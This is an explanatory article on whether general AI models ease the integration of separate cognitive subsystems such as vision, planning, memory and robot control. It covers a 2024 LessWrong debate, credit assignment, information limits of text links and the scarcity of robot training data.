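# Whether general AI capability makes it easier to join separate cognitive subsystems

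## What integration means, and the dispute over it

In artificial intelligence (AI), integration means making the parts of a system work together to do what none of them can do alone. A part with its own job, such as seeing, planning, remembering or moving, is called a subsystem. Researchers have joined subsystems since the 1960s, mostly by designing the connections themselves. Large language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and follow instructions on almost any subject. Researchers can now make one of these models part of the system and have it connect the other parts. People who follow the field disagree about how much easier this makes integration, and their answers affect how soon they expect AI that can do most of what people do.

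Suppose a household buys an assistant to cook dinner. It has to see the kitchen, plan a meal, remember that one of the children cannot eat nuts, and move a robot arm. Each task has its own subsystem, which works well alone. The vision software draws a labelled box around every item on the counter, the planner turns a list of ingredients into a recipe, a database holds the family's preferences, and the arm's controller moves the gripper to any position an engineer types in.

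Integration is the work of solving the problems that keep these four programs from cooking a meal together. The vision software gives the tomato's position in pixels, but the controller needs it in centimetres from the base of the arm, along with some idea of how hard to squeeze. The note about nuts is in the database, but it only helps if something looks it up before the planner picks the pesto. The controller may send commands a hundred times a second while the planner may take ten seconds to produce a step, so something has to handle the difference in speed. And if the vision software labels the mustard as honey, the planner will produce a cake recipe that would work with honey but tastes disgusting with mustard.

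A person standing in the kitchen could easily do much of it: read the labels, check the note, notice that the honey looks wrong, and call out directions to whoever was working the arm. A general model might be able to stand in for that person. A general model is one trained model, usually a large language model, that handles many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each. On the general-model view, such a model can join the other subsystems, and integration gets easier as models improve. On the learned-connection view, the links between subsystems have to be learned from data, and learning them is the main bottleneck. The feel of a tomato starting to give under the gripper is hard to put into words, so spoken directions may convey it poorly.

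### Four ways to connect the parts

Engineers can link the vision software to the arm in several ways, which differ in what crosses the link and in where the link comes from.

| Connection | What crosses it | Where it comes from | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written interface | Fixed fields | Engineers design the format | The vision software fills in "tomato" and three coordinates, and the controller reads them |
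| Language interface | Ordinary text or code | A general model reads and writes it | The model reads a description of the counter and writes "pick up the ripe tomato by the sink" |
| Learned connection | Vectors (long lists of numbers) | Training sets the weights of the link | A trained layer turns the vision software's internal numbers into numbers the controller can use |
| One network, no separate parts | No boundary to cross | Training shapes the whole network | Camera images and a request go in, and arm movements come out |

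A hand-written interface is exact and easy to inspect, but it carries only what its designers thought of. If they left out a field for ripeness, the controller will never receive that information. A language interface can carry nearly anything a person could write down, including things nobody planned for, but it is slow and imprecise about quantities. Learned connections can carry detail that no language has words for, though engineers need examples to train them on and usually cannot read what passes through.

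Real systems mix these approaches. A robot may take instructions in words but use a hand-written format for its joint angles. The distinction between a learned connection and a single network is also not always clear-cut, since engineers can train two networks separately, join them with a learned connection, and then train the combined system as a single network.

### Gradients and end-to-end training

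Much of the disagreement depends on how neural networks learn. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers run an example through it and measure the error in the output. They then compute the gradient, which shows how much the error would change if each weight were increased slightly. They adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat the process many times.

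An example with two weights shows how this relates to integration. Suppose the vision software multiplies a camera measurement x by a weight a to get a distance d, and the controller multiplies d by a weight b to get the arm's reach, r. The tomato is 30 centimetres away. With x = 10, a = 3 and b = 1.1, the vision software correctly outputs a distance of 30, but the arm reaches 33 and knocks the tomato over. If the error E is the square of the miss, then E = (r − 30)² = 9.

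A team that tested only the vision software would find nothing to fix. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts together so as to improve the final output, so it uses the gradient of the final error for both weights:

∂E/∂b = 2(r − 30) · d = 2 × 3 × 30 = 180

∂E/∂a = 2(r − 30) · b · x = 2 × 3 × 1.1 × 10 = 66

Both gradients are positive, so both weights should decrease. Subtracting one ten-thousandth of each gradient gives b = 1.082 and a = 2.9934. The arm now reaches about 32.4 centimetres, and the error has dropped from 9 to about 5.7.

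The vision software's distance estimate, d, has meanwhile slipped from 30 to 29.93. It is now slightly wrong as a measure of distance because training has begun to use it to compensate for a fault in the arm. End-to-end training is attractive because the parts adapt to each other's quirks without anyone having to find those quirks first. But after enough of it, d may no longer mean distance in any sense an engineer could check, and a replacement arm would miss.

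The formula for correcting the vision weight a also contains the controller's weight b, because the correction reaches the vision software only by passing back through the controller and the link between them. Some links block it. If a hand-written interface rounds every distance to the nearest ten centimetres, for example, a message of 30 centimetres stays the same after a tiny change in a, so the reach does not change and the gradient for a is zero. Links that carry sentences have the same problem, because a sentence cannot change by a tiny amount. Engineers can get around this with reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts the task many times and strengthens whatever came before a success. But one score per attempt gives far less information than a gradient about which weights to change.

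The correction still works when a part is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while engineers train something attached to it. If b stays at 1.1, the formula for a still works, with b as a constant. Engineers can therefore freeze existing large models and train only a small link between them.

### The 2024 exchange

Seth Herd set out the general-model view in *Real AGI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong. His main aim was to define "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). People used the term for anything from existing language models to machines far beyond human ability, and Herd thought this was producing disagreements that were not real. He proposed reserving "AGI" for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", meaning systems that can think longer to be more accurate, think about their own thinking, pursue goals without close direction, and keep learning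 from experience after release.

Herd wrote that after more than two decades of studying how the brain carries out complex thought, he was fairly sure that human ability comes from several brain subsystems working together. He expected AI to advance in a similar way, with developers adding the missing capacities to language models. He also expected the capacities to help each other, because a system that learns can keep the result of a long stretch of reasoning and use the strategies it has learned to shorten the next one. The dispute began with his claim that adding each capacity "seems relatively easy (compared to developing language models)".

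One commenter had the opposite intuition, that integrating all these abilities would be much harder than building a language model, and asked Herd to explain. Herd replied that the language model supplies most of what each ability needs. In Herd's view, OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had shown how straightforward reasoning was once models reached the level of GPT-4. Herd described reflection as only the model applying its intelligence to its own thoughts, and said that models already had some autonomy because they chose their own subgoals, though they needed to get better at it. The commenter thought it was too early to conclude much from o1.

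The o1 example supports Herd less directly than it seems to. OpenAI got those longer chains of reasoning by training the language model further rather than attaching a separate reasoning subsystem. That is good evidence that AI can gain a missing capacity quickly, but little evidence of how hard it is to join separate subsystems.

Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter under *Real AGI*, pointed out that different groups were already building most of the pieces, so no single project could keep the world safe by leaving one of them out. Engineers use the name "integration hell" for what happens when they try to make many components run together. Helm-Burger granted that this is often a real struggle, but called it "a predictably solvable challenge", provided that the components work together in theory. Someone who thinks that separately built parts lack the right links to begin with will not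 accept that assumption.

The main objection in the thread came from a commenter, probably Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo who works on mathematical theories of decision-making. The commenter replied to Helm-Burger that hooking up subsystems is "predictably harder" than Helm-Burger was implying. The commenter argued that the only thing people get to work in AI is "optimization under minimal structural assumptions", meaning that researchers succeed when they set a target, impose little design of their own and let training find the rest. The commenter concluded that "the connections between subsystems will have to be learned not hardcoded", expected this to be a bottleneck, and thought it very possible that a unified system would succeed first.

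That objection contains two predictions, that engineers will need learned connections between subsystems and that a single network may make the subsystems unnecessary. One could be true without the other. For example, if learned connections turn out to be easy to train, a system made of parts could still work better than a single network.

Herd agreed that integration had been difficult in the past. He had worked on two major projects to connect the components of cognitive architectures, which are programs that specify the fixed parts of a mind and how they interact, and "it was a nightmare, as you say". But he did not think that experience applied to language models. He said developers were already making rapid progress in connecting them to other systems, and he attributed this to the models' generality, which makes them better both at controlling other subsystems and at taking in information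 from them. Helm-Burger also accepted the objection for "dumb subsystems", but said the situation is different when one of the subsystems is a general intelligence. He wrote that robotics is always hard, yet there had been a series of successes in using language models to control robots. He expected other barriers, such as using a keyboard and mouse, to be overcome faster than past trends suggested.

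Helm-Burger also pointed to a forecast he had made a couple of years earlier, that models would move quickly from text alone to text and images. Some people had told him it would take more than five years. By 2024 the leading models commonly handled both. The objector replied that this was no surprise, because handling images is "still a token prediction problem". A token is a small chunk of data, such as a piece of a word, and language models learn by predicting the next one. In the objector's view, images were easy because developers could feed them into the same kind of training. The objector thought the other problems would need new insights, but only "modestly more" of them, which is a milder position than the objector's original one.

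Nobody in the thread ran an experiment or cited one in any detail, and part of Herd's case was impossible to check. He said he could see fairly direct routes to each missing capacity, but he would not describe his idea for improving one kind of memory because he feared speeding up dangerous work. He also mentioned inside information that another kind of learning was going well in at least one project. His reasons for holding back were respectable, but readers have only his word for these claims.

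### Three questions in one argument

The participants moved freely between asking whether integration is hard, whether generality makes it easier, and whether integration determines when general AI arrives. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The three disagreed less than they seemed to about whether integration is hard. All of them accepted that joining conventional components is difficult. Herd meant that integration was "easy" compared with building language models, one of the most expensive undertakings in computing, so it could still occupy thousands of engineers. When pressed, he explained that "easy" was compatible with about five years of work.

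The question is whether integration gets easier as models become more general, which could happen even if it remains hard. The thread describes two ways a general model might help. It can be part of the finished system, reading the labels and directing the arm. It can also act as an engineer, writing the code and running the training that joins other parts, in which case it may not be part of the finished system. Helm-Burger meant this second role when he wrote that the work speeds up as the system under construction becomes able to assist with it. The distinction weakens the contrast between the two views, because a model that was good enough at engineering could also build learned connections.

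Language models' ability to interpret images complicates both sides' arguments. The models gained it quickly, as Helm-Burger had predicted. But developers achieved this by training models on images, so it shows quick learning rather than a finished language model working out for itself how to use a camera.

Integration determines when general AI arrives only if it is the slowest remaining step, and two remarks in the thread suggest that it might not be. The objector also complained of a missing ability, writing that "agency is not sequence prediction + a few hacks". If no subsystem can yet pursue a goal reliably for weeks, better links between subsystems will not provide that ability. Another commenter wondered whether AI would consist of separate systems connected by narrow channels, or whether developers would feed all the raw data into one learning system, which would probably form semi-independent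 parts. Herd answered that people were working on both approaches and that either could succeed. If the single system succeeds first, the difficulty of joining separately built parts will not have affected when general AI arrives.

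## The case that a general model can join the parts

Herd had made the case in more detail in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, published in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Programmers had just begun wrapping language models in scripts that gave them goals, tools and notes from earlier steps. AutoGPT, one of the best known, had the model divide a user's goal into smaller goals, then called the model again after each step to check whether the step had worked. Engineers call the software around a model a scaffold, and Herd called the model and scaffold together a "language model cognitive architecture". On *Language model cognitive architecture*, a forum topic page that Herd edited, the model is a sort of "cognitive engine", and other components fill the gaps in its abilities.

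Herd compared AutoGPT and two similar projects, HuggingGPT and Reflexion, with ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that psychologists use to simulate human thought. ACT-R has separate modules for jobs such as seeing, remembering and moving, and a central part that uses if-then rules to choose the next action. The central part compares the "if" side of each rule with what the modules currently hold, and carries out a rule that matches. Herd pointed out that the three projects had between them built a version of every capacity in a diagram of ACT-R from about 2013, with a language model in place of the rules.

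The model does the same job as the rules, but it can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for. In the kitchen example, an ACT-R-style system would need a rule that links the note about nuts to the choice of recipe, and some way to determine that pesto contains nuts. A language model that receives the note and the recipe together can make the link from what it learned about pesto in training.

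Psychologists use the term "executive function" for how people direct their own thinking, such as choosing a goal, noticing that a plan has failed and switching to another. Herd observed that a chatbot's user supplies this function for it. The user has a goal, writes a prompt, judges the answer, and tries a different prompt if it is poor. A scaffold gives this work to the model by prompting it with the questions users would otherwise ask themselves. When a tool returns something useless, the model can reword the request, try another tool, give up on that approach or ask a person for help.

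Herd saw the most promise in the way HuggingGPT connected its tools. Its developers put descriptions of software from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, into ChatGPT's prompt. ChatGPT picked a tool from its description and, given between one and forty examples, wrote the request in the right format. It could solve problems that took several tools in turn, such as finding, identifying and counting the objects in a picture. Nobody had trained ChatGPT and the tools together. Each link consisted of a description and some examples, so Herd expected the method to work for a much wider range of software. He thought an agent might eventually find a tool on the web, read its documentation and start using it. He also noted that the early version's success rate was not close to 100%. The descriptions did not all fit in the prompt, so the developers had to add a step to shortlist them.

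### How the parts could improve one another

Herd also expected each added capacity to make the others more useful. In one of his examples, an agent tries to order a hairbrush online and fails. The agent has an episodic memory, a store of particular past experiences. In 2023 this was usually a collection of text files from earlier steps. Software searches for the files that most resemble a cue and pastes them into the model's prompt.

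If the cue is just "ordering a hairbrush", the search could return anything about hairbrushes or orders. Executive function makes the memory more useful by choosing a more specific cue. To do this, the scaffold first prompts the model to identify which part of the task was difficult. If the agent found a hairbrush but could not complete the order, the cue becomes the ordering process, and the search returns earlier orders from similar websites. If it never found a hairbrush, the cue becomes the product, and the search may return an episode in which a shop used another name for it or showed only a picture.

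Memory helps executive function in return, because the agent can look up which tools worked on similar problems before it chooses one. Retrieval also keeps the prompt short, and Herd thought GPT-4 worked better with a short, relevant prompt than with a long one. He expected progress to compound, because an improvement to one part would raise the value of the rest.

The same dependence can spread mistakes. If the model misidentifies why the order failed, a better memory will find closer matches to the wrong problem. The hairbrush example is also a thought experiment. The best demonstration Herd could cite was a simulated world in which GPT-driven characters summarised important events and drew on them later. The abilities of AutoGPT and a similar project, BabyAGI, were largely untested.

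### One general part among many simple ones

Helm-Burger's distinction in *Real AGI* between "dumb subsystems" and a general one helps explain why past difficulty in joining subsystems might be a poor guide to future difficulty. Engineers who join two dumb subsystems have to foresee every mismatch between them, because each accepts only the input its designers planned for. When one of the two is a general model, it can adapt to the other, which can stay as it is.

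The benefit grows with the number of parts. Suppose a system has eight parts and each needs to exchange information with every other. Joining them pairwise takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 interfaces, while connecting each part only to a central general model takes eight. Adding a ninth part takes eight more interfaces in the first design and one more in the second.

Engineers could get the same number of links without a general model by having every part use one shared format. ACT-R already has a central part, and Herd had worked on a version whose components were meant to be interchangeable, but that team got only as far as replacing one component with a neural network for vision. So a central hub is not enough. The case for a general model also depends on each of the eight links being easy to build, and the reason to expect this is that a language model can work from a description written for people.

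A hub also has drawbacks. Every message between two parts travels over two links instead of one, and an error in how the central model interprets a message can reach all eight parts. Few real systems need all 28 direct links anyway. The recipe planner may never need to exchange anything with the robot arm, for example, though a camera and the arm may need a fast direct connection.

Helm-Burger treated joining the general model's own memory, reasoning and senses as a separate question. He conceded that this was hard, but he expected excellent, well-funded engineering teams to manage it and doubted that it would block every team for years. This is a weaker argument for the general-model view because it relies on money and talent rather than on anything the model does.

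### Joining parts at run time and writing the code that joins them

In Herd's architecture, the model joins the parts while the system runs. A model could also write and debug the code that connects the parts, but that approach requires different resources and has different weaknesses.

The vision software gives the tomato's position in pixels. A model working at run time could estimate from this how far the arm should reach, and repeat the estimate for every tomato. A model working as an engineer could instead write a short program that converts pixels to centimetres, check it against ruler measurements, and leave it to run. The program would be faster, cheaper to run and more consistent, and the finished kitchen assistant might not need a language model for that link.

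The program would also fail if someone moved the camera, because it handles only the conditions its author planned for. A model at run time might detect that the arm keeps missing to the left and identify the cause. Run-time joining therefore suits links where surprises are common and speed matters little, such as deciding what to do about a missing ingredient, while connecting code is better for links that carry the same kind of message thousands of times. A model can also monitor the running system and rewrite the conversion program when it stops working.

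Evidence for one mechanism may have little bearing on the other. A language model could be too slow to control a robot arm and still be very good at writing the software that controls it.

### What catching mistakes is worth

Much of the case for run-time joining depends on the model's ability to notice failures. Suppose cooking dinner takes twenty steps, and each step works 95% of the time regardless of how the others went. The chance that all twenty work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

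Now suppose that the model checks every step, catches 80% of the failures and tries those steps once more. A step succeeds if it works the first time, or if it fails, the model notices, and the second attempt works:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

The whole dinner now succeeds with probability 0.988²⁰, or about 79%. The model has to check all twenty steps, but on average it repeats fewer than one per dinner.

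| Assumption | Each step succeeds | All twenty succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 95% | 36% |
| Catches 40% of failures, one retry | 96.9% | 53% |
| Catches 80%, but a retry works only half the time | 97% | 54% |
| Catches 80%, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Catches 80%, unlimited retries | 99.0% | 81% |
| Catches every failure, one retry | 99.75% | 95% |

Detecting every failure adds sixteen percentage points, but allowing unlimited retries adds only two, because the model retries only the failures it detects. Retrying also helps much less when the cause of the failure persists, as it would if the arm's controller had the wrong measurements. Some failures, such as squashing a tomato, cannot be undone, so the arm cannot retry those steps.

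This arithmetic makes it plausible that integration will get easier as general models improve. A better model might catch more failures and choose better second attempts in every part of the system, without anyone improving the parts themselves. But better parts would help too. If engineers raised the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%, all twenty steps would succeed 82% of the time without any checking.

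### What the model has to be able to do

The argument assumes that the model can read what each part produces, tell when it is wrong, and act on it in time.

A general model can easily read a part's output when it is text, code or a labelled picture. This is harder when the useful information exists only as long lists of numbers inside a neural network, or as pressure on a gripper. In a footnote to *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd judged that plain language and simple software interfaces, despite their limited bandwidth, would be adequate for "a good deal of cognitive work". He gave little support for that judgement, and someone who favours learned connections would dispute this point first. He also considered it a substantial limitation that the agents of 2023 could store memories only as text, since the human brain is thought to use much richer representations.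 He suggested that agents could search stored vectors instead, which would mean adding something close to a learned connection.

A model may also read an output correctly but be unable to tell that the output is wrong. If the vision software labels the mustard as honey and the model receives only the label, it can't detect the mistake without something to compare the label with, such as the original picture or a shopping list with no honey on it. The model also has to catch its own errors, because in this design it makes the plans and decides which outputs to trust.

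In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (February 2026), Herd himself later argued that language models lack many of the skills people use to manage and check their own thinking. He relied mostly on a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more time considering how to approach a problem, while the models often repeated checks they had already made.

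Kargupta and colleagues also tested a scaffold-like remedy, prompting models to use the kind of thinking that had helped most on each type of problem. This improved results substantially for some models and problems but made them worse almost as often. The harm tended to be greater for weaker models, which fits the idea that scaffolds work better with stronger ones. But the researchers did not test the remedy on DeepSeek R1, the strongest model in the study, so they could not show whether the benefit keeps growing as models improve.

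Other work that Herd reviewed suggests that models have information about their own mistakes but fail to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer unanswerable questions, and that some expressed doubt while reasoning but then answered confidently. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers inside models and could partly predict which answers were correct, though the classifiers worked less well when applied to a different topic. Outside software could then use those predictions to decide when a model should stop reasoning. These results are encouraging for the view that a general model can join the parts, but the researchers had to train the classifiers that made the information usable.

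These studies mostly tested open models from 2025, and Herd thought that newer systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were probably somewhat better. The studies also measured how well models judge their own reasoning, and a model might be better or worse at spotting a fault in a camera or a database.

The remaining assumption is that the model is fast enough. A controller that sends a hundred commands a second has ten milliseconds for each one, far less than a large model needs to write a paragraph about what to do next. Engineers can have the model choose a target and leave the fast corrections to the controller. But then, when a tomato starts to slip, the model responds too late for its general knowledge to help the controller.

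### Herd's caveats and later changes of view

In 2023, Herd expected many things to work less well than they might, "for deep reasons that will slow development". Calls to the best models were slow and expensive, and he thought this might hold the approach back or push developers towards systems that did their central processing in something other than language. He also thought it quite possible that larger models would overtake the approach. AutoGPT had done little of real use by then, and it often got stuck in loops or went off task. Herd saw obvious ways to fix this but did not claim to know how long a highly capable version would take.

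Part of the caveat about larger models came true. When Herd reviewed ways of improving models' reasoning in February 2026, he left out older scaffolds such as tree-of-thought, which had a model explore several lines of reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason had largely overtaken them. Training gave these models, as it had o1, some of the executive function that Herd had wanted scaffolds to supply.

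By April 2025, Herd had become less optimistic about the agents themselves. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, he reported that developers had already built several kinds of memory for language models, but that agents were not ready to direct them and people still decided what the agents should learn. He concluded that "agent incompetence is the major blocker right now", and that agents could do little of use unless someone had carefully designed or trained them for the specific task. He admitted that agent development faced more challenges than he had first expected.

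In 2023, Herd presented the language model as good enough to be the central part of a system, and the capacities missing around it as the main thing to add. By 2025, some of those capacities existed in limited form, but the model could not yet use them well. If he is right, better models could still solve the problem, as the general-model view predicts. But connecting a part to a model does little good until the model has the skill to use it, so being able to connect parts quickly does not guarantee a working system soon.

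In September 2026, Herd's forum profile still included the larger claim that adding episodic memory and executive function to language models could give them all of humans' cognitive capacities. He has reason to hope this route succeeds, because he thinks systems that reason in English would be easier to keep safe than the alternatives. He wrote in the profile that he had not received enough careful criticism to know whether his hopes for such systems were wishful thinking, and that this was why he had not started helping to build one.

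## The case that connections must be learned, and that this is the hard part

The objector in the 2024 exchange began by claiming that the only thing people get to work in AI research is "optimization under minimal structural assumptions". The best-known defence of that idea is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton found the same pattern repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a rival method that relies on large amounts of computing, through search or learning, overtakes theirs.

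The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In the 1970s, speech programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods. In computer vision, deep networks later replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about things like space and objects, and build in only methods that can discover them.

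Sutton did not discuss joining subsystems, but the lesson is easy to extend to them. Engineers who divide a kitchen assistant into vision, planning, memory and movement have built in a theory of how a mind divides up. Each hand-written interface adds a theory of what information one part needs from another. The engineers add a field for a tomato's ripeness, then find that the controller also needs fields for whether the tomato is wet and whether the pan handle is hot, and by Sutton's reasoning they will never finish adding fields.

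The lesson doesn't settle the dispute, though, because a general model is itself learned on a huge scale. Nobody wrote the rule that lets a language model connect a nut allergy with pesto, so a language interface isn't hardcoded in the sense Sutton criticised. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made excellent use of computing, but he expects their dependence on a finite stock of human writing to hold them back. The lesson is therefore a reason to doubt hand-written interfaces in the long term, but it doesn't show whether words or learned connections are the better way to join subsystems. That depends on more specific arguments about gradients, information and data.

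### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which part of a system deserves the credit or blame for a result. Suppose the vision software f, with weights θ, turns an image x into internal numbers z. A link g turns z into a message m, the controller h turns m into an action a, and E is the final error:

x → z = f(x; θ) → m = g(z) → a = h(m) → E

The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for the vision software's weights:

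∂E/∂θ = ∂E/∂a · ∂a/∂m · ∂m/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

The third factor, ∂m/∂z, belongs to the link. The factors are multiplied, so if this one is zero, the whole product is zero. In the earlier tomato example, the factors were 6, 1.1, 1 and 10, which gave a gradient of 66. If the link rounds distances or sends words, the 1 becomes a 0 and no correction reaches the vision software.

Links made of fixed code vary more in whether a gradient can pass through them. A formula that converts pixels to centimetres has a derivative, so a gradient can pass through it if engineers write it in software that tracks derivatives. But training can't change the formula itself, so it will never start sending other information, such as ripeness. Gradients can't pass through most ordinary code, which is full of table lookups and calls to other programs.

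Separately trained parts can be very good at the wrong things. The vision software keeps improving at drawing labelled boxes because that is what its designers scored, even if the controller mostly needs to know how soft the tomato is.

Robot developers sometimes block the gradient on purpose, however. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of attaching a new movement module to a trained vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The new module started with random weights, and its gradients damaged what the larger model had already learned. One robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of rubbish instead. The researchers stopped the module's gradients from reaching the larger model, which they trained separately to predict robot actions written as tokens.

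The cut uses a "stop-gradient" operation, which *FineART* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, defines as sg(x) = x when the network runs and ∂sg(x)/∂x = 0 when it trains. The operation passes the message through unchanged but sets the third factor in the chain rule to zero. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the technique as a refinement that developers can use with several kinds of movement module.

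This work supports half of the credit-assignment argument. The larger model had to adapt, since robots scored 0% when the researchers kept it frozen. But it could learn from its own error signal, without one sent back through the link, because the researchers had recordings of the right actions to use as targets.

### Training through words without a gradient

Reinforcement learning offers a more general reply. Suppose a model chooses message m with probability p(m), which depends on its weights θ, and the whole attempt then earns a score R. A standard result gives the direction that raises the average score:

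∂(average R)/∂θ = average of [R · ∂ log p(m)/∂θ]

The formula uses only the score and the probability the model gave to the message it sent. It contains no derivative of the link or the controller, so the receiver can be a frozen network, ordinary code or a person.

The drawback is that the score is noisy. If a dinner takes twenty messages and one of them ruins it, the low score counts against all twenty. Identifying the bad message takes many dinners, and ruined dinners are expensive if a real robot has to cook them.

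Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used this approach for its model *Kimi K2.5* (2026). One copy of the model, the orchestrator, divides a job among subagents, which are other language models that work in parallel. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning but froze the subagents and treated their answers as part of the environment. It avoided training both together because it expected instability and trouble with credit assignment, since a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did.

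Even with one side frozen, the final score was not enough to guide training. The orchestrator could end up doing everything itself, so the team added a reward for creating subagents. That reward could encourage it to create many pointless subagents, so the team also rewarded subtasks that the subagents finished. Both extra rewards were reduced to zero during training. On broad searches, the trained group scored 79.0% on a measure of correct and complete results, against 72.8% for a single agent.

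Engineers can therefore train a model to work with others through text at industrial scale. But only one side of the link was trained. Its partners were language models that could already read instructions, which makes them easier to work with than a gripper. Public examples are also rare. A May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found no other industrial system in its pool whose developers had disclosed training the orchestrator this way, though companies may do so without publishing it.

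### Information lost in the link

Even a well-trained message may be too small for the job. Let X be what the sensors pick up, Z the message and A the action. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If A depends on X only through Z, so that the chain is X → Z → A, then

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;Z)

This is called the data processing inequality. The proof takes the information that Z and A together carry about X and splits it in two ways:

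I(X; Z, A) = I(X;Z) + I(X;A | Z) = I(X;A) + I(X;Z | A)

The term I(X;A | Z) is the information A adds about X once Z is known, and in this chain it is zero. Since I(X;Z | A) cannot be negative, I(X;A) cannot exceed I(X;Z). However clever the controller is, it can't recover a detail that the message left out.

By a rough estimate, words might carry far less information than a robot arm receives. An arm with seven joints that takes 50 updates a second, with 10 bits for each joint position, receives 7 × 50 × 10 = 3,500 bits a second. A language model that writes ten tokens a second from a vocabulary of about 130,000 can send at most 17 bits per token, or 170 bits a second, which is about a twentieth as much. Real sentences carry even less, because the next word is often easy to guess.

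The figure for the arm is also too high. Arms move smoothly, so each position is close to the last, and Driess and colleagues used an encoding that takes advantage of this. It describes each joint's path as a sum of waves, rounds the result and gives common patterns short codes. Both figures are therefore upper limits, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than twentyfold.

The main reply to this argument is that a skilled controller needs only a short command, just as a person asked to pass the salt doesn't need to be told how to bend their elbow. The inequality assumes that the controller gets all its information about the world from the message, but a controller may have its own camera and touch sensors. If S is the readings from those sensors, the limit becomes I(X;A) ≤ I(X; Z, S), and the message has to supply only what the controller can't sense. Twenty bits are enough to pick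 one of a million commands, and two tokens can carry that many.

But a robot arm's controller usually gets its skill from training, so this reply makes the link easier to build by giving the controller more to learn. It also covers only messages from the planner to the arm. To decide whether a tomato is too soft to slice, the planner needs information from the gripper, and a message like "a bit soft" may not be precise enough.

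*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information one language model passes to another through text. A small model read a long document, such as a patient's records, and wrote a summary. A larger model then answered questions from the summary alone. The mutual information between document and summary, I(X;Z), measured in bits per token of summary, closely tracked the whole system's performance. Enlarging the model that wrote the summary helped much more than enlarging the model that read it. On medical questions, going from about 1 billion weights to 7 billion in the writer improved accuracy by 60%, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion in the reader improved it by 12% at most.

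People who favour learned connections can take this as evidence that the link between the models limits the whole system. But the remedy fits the general-model view better, because a larger model wrote better summaries without anyone training the two models to work together. The 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 conveyed 5.5 times as much information about the document per token as the 1.5-billion-weight version.

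The best small writers helped the system score four percentage points higher on the medical questions than GPT-4o did alone. This is compatible with the inequality, which limits only how much information a summary can keep, because a summary that leaves out distractions can be easier for a reader to use. However, the documents were already text, so the study can't show whether a larger model would be better at describing how a tomato feels.

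### Scarce records of the parts working together

To train a connection, engineers need examples that show what happened on both sides of it. For the kitchen assistant, a good example would include the request, the camera images, the arm's joint positions and the force of the grip, all recorded at the same moments.

No public collection of robot recordings is nearly as large as the supply of text. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Robot recordings are usually made by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the robot's state and the camera images. Every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, who often can't feel what the gripper is touching, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings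 are useful.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of teleoperated robot data at the time held about one year. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from it. Simulators work well for flying and walking but much less well for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

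Companies have since collected much more. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI, which made *GEN-0*, announced 270,000 hours of real-world recordings and said that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Its next model, GEN-1, used half a million hours, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, used more than 100,000 hours that people had recorded with handheld grippers. O'Shei (2026) reported in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA has a million hours of first-person video of people doing tasks and released a tenth of it in November 2026.

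| Collection | Approximate length in years | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of a large vision-language model | 100,000 | Text and images |
| YouTube | 35,000 | Video |
| NVIDIA's full collection | 114 | First-person video, head and hand positions, descriptions in words |
| GEN-1 | 57 | Real-world recordings |
| GEN-0 | 31 | Recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
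| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 11 | Recordings from handheld grippers, with labels in words |
| Largest teleoperated collection, as of August 2025 | 1 | Video and robot joint positions |

Goldberg said that at the 2025 rate, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away, but that rate didn't last. GEN-1's 57 years of data would have to double about eleven times to reach 100,000, which would take eleven years at one doubling a year and less than six at two. Robots may also need far less data than that, because many start from models that can already recognize a tomato.

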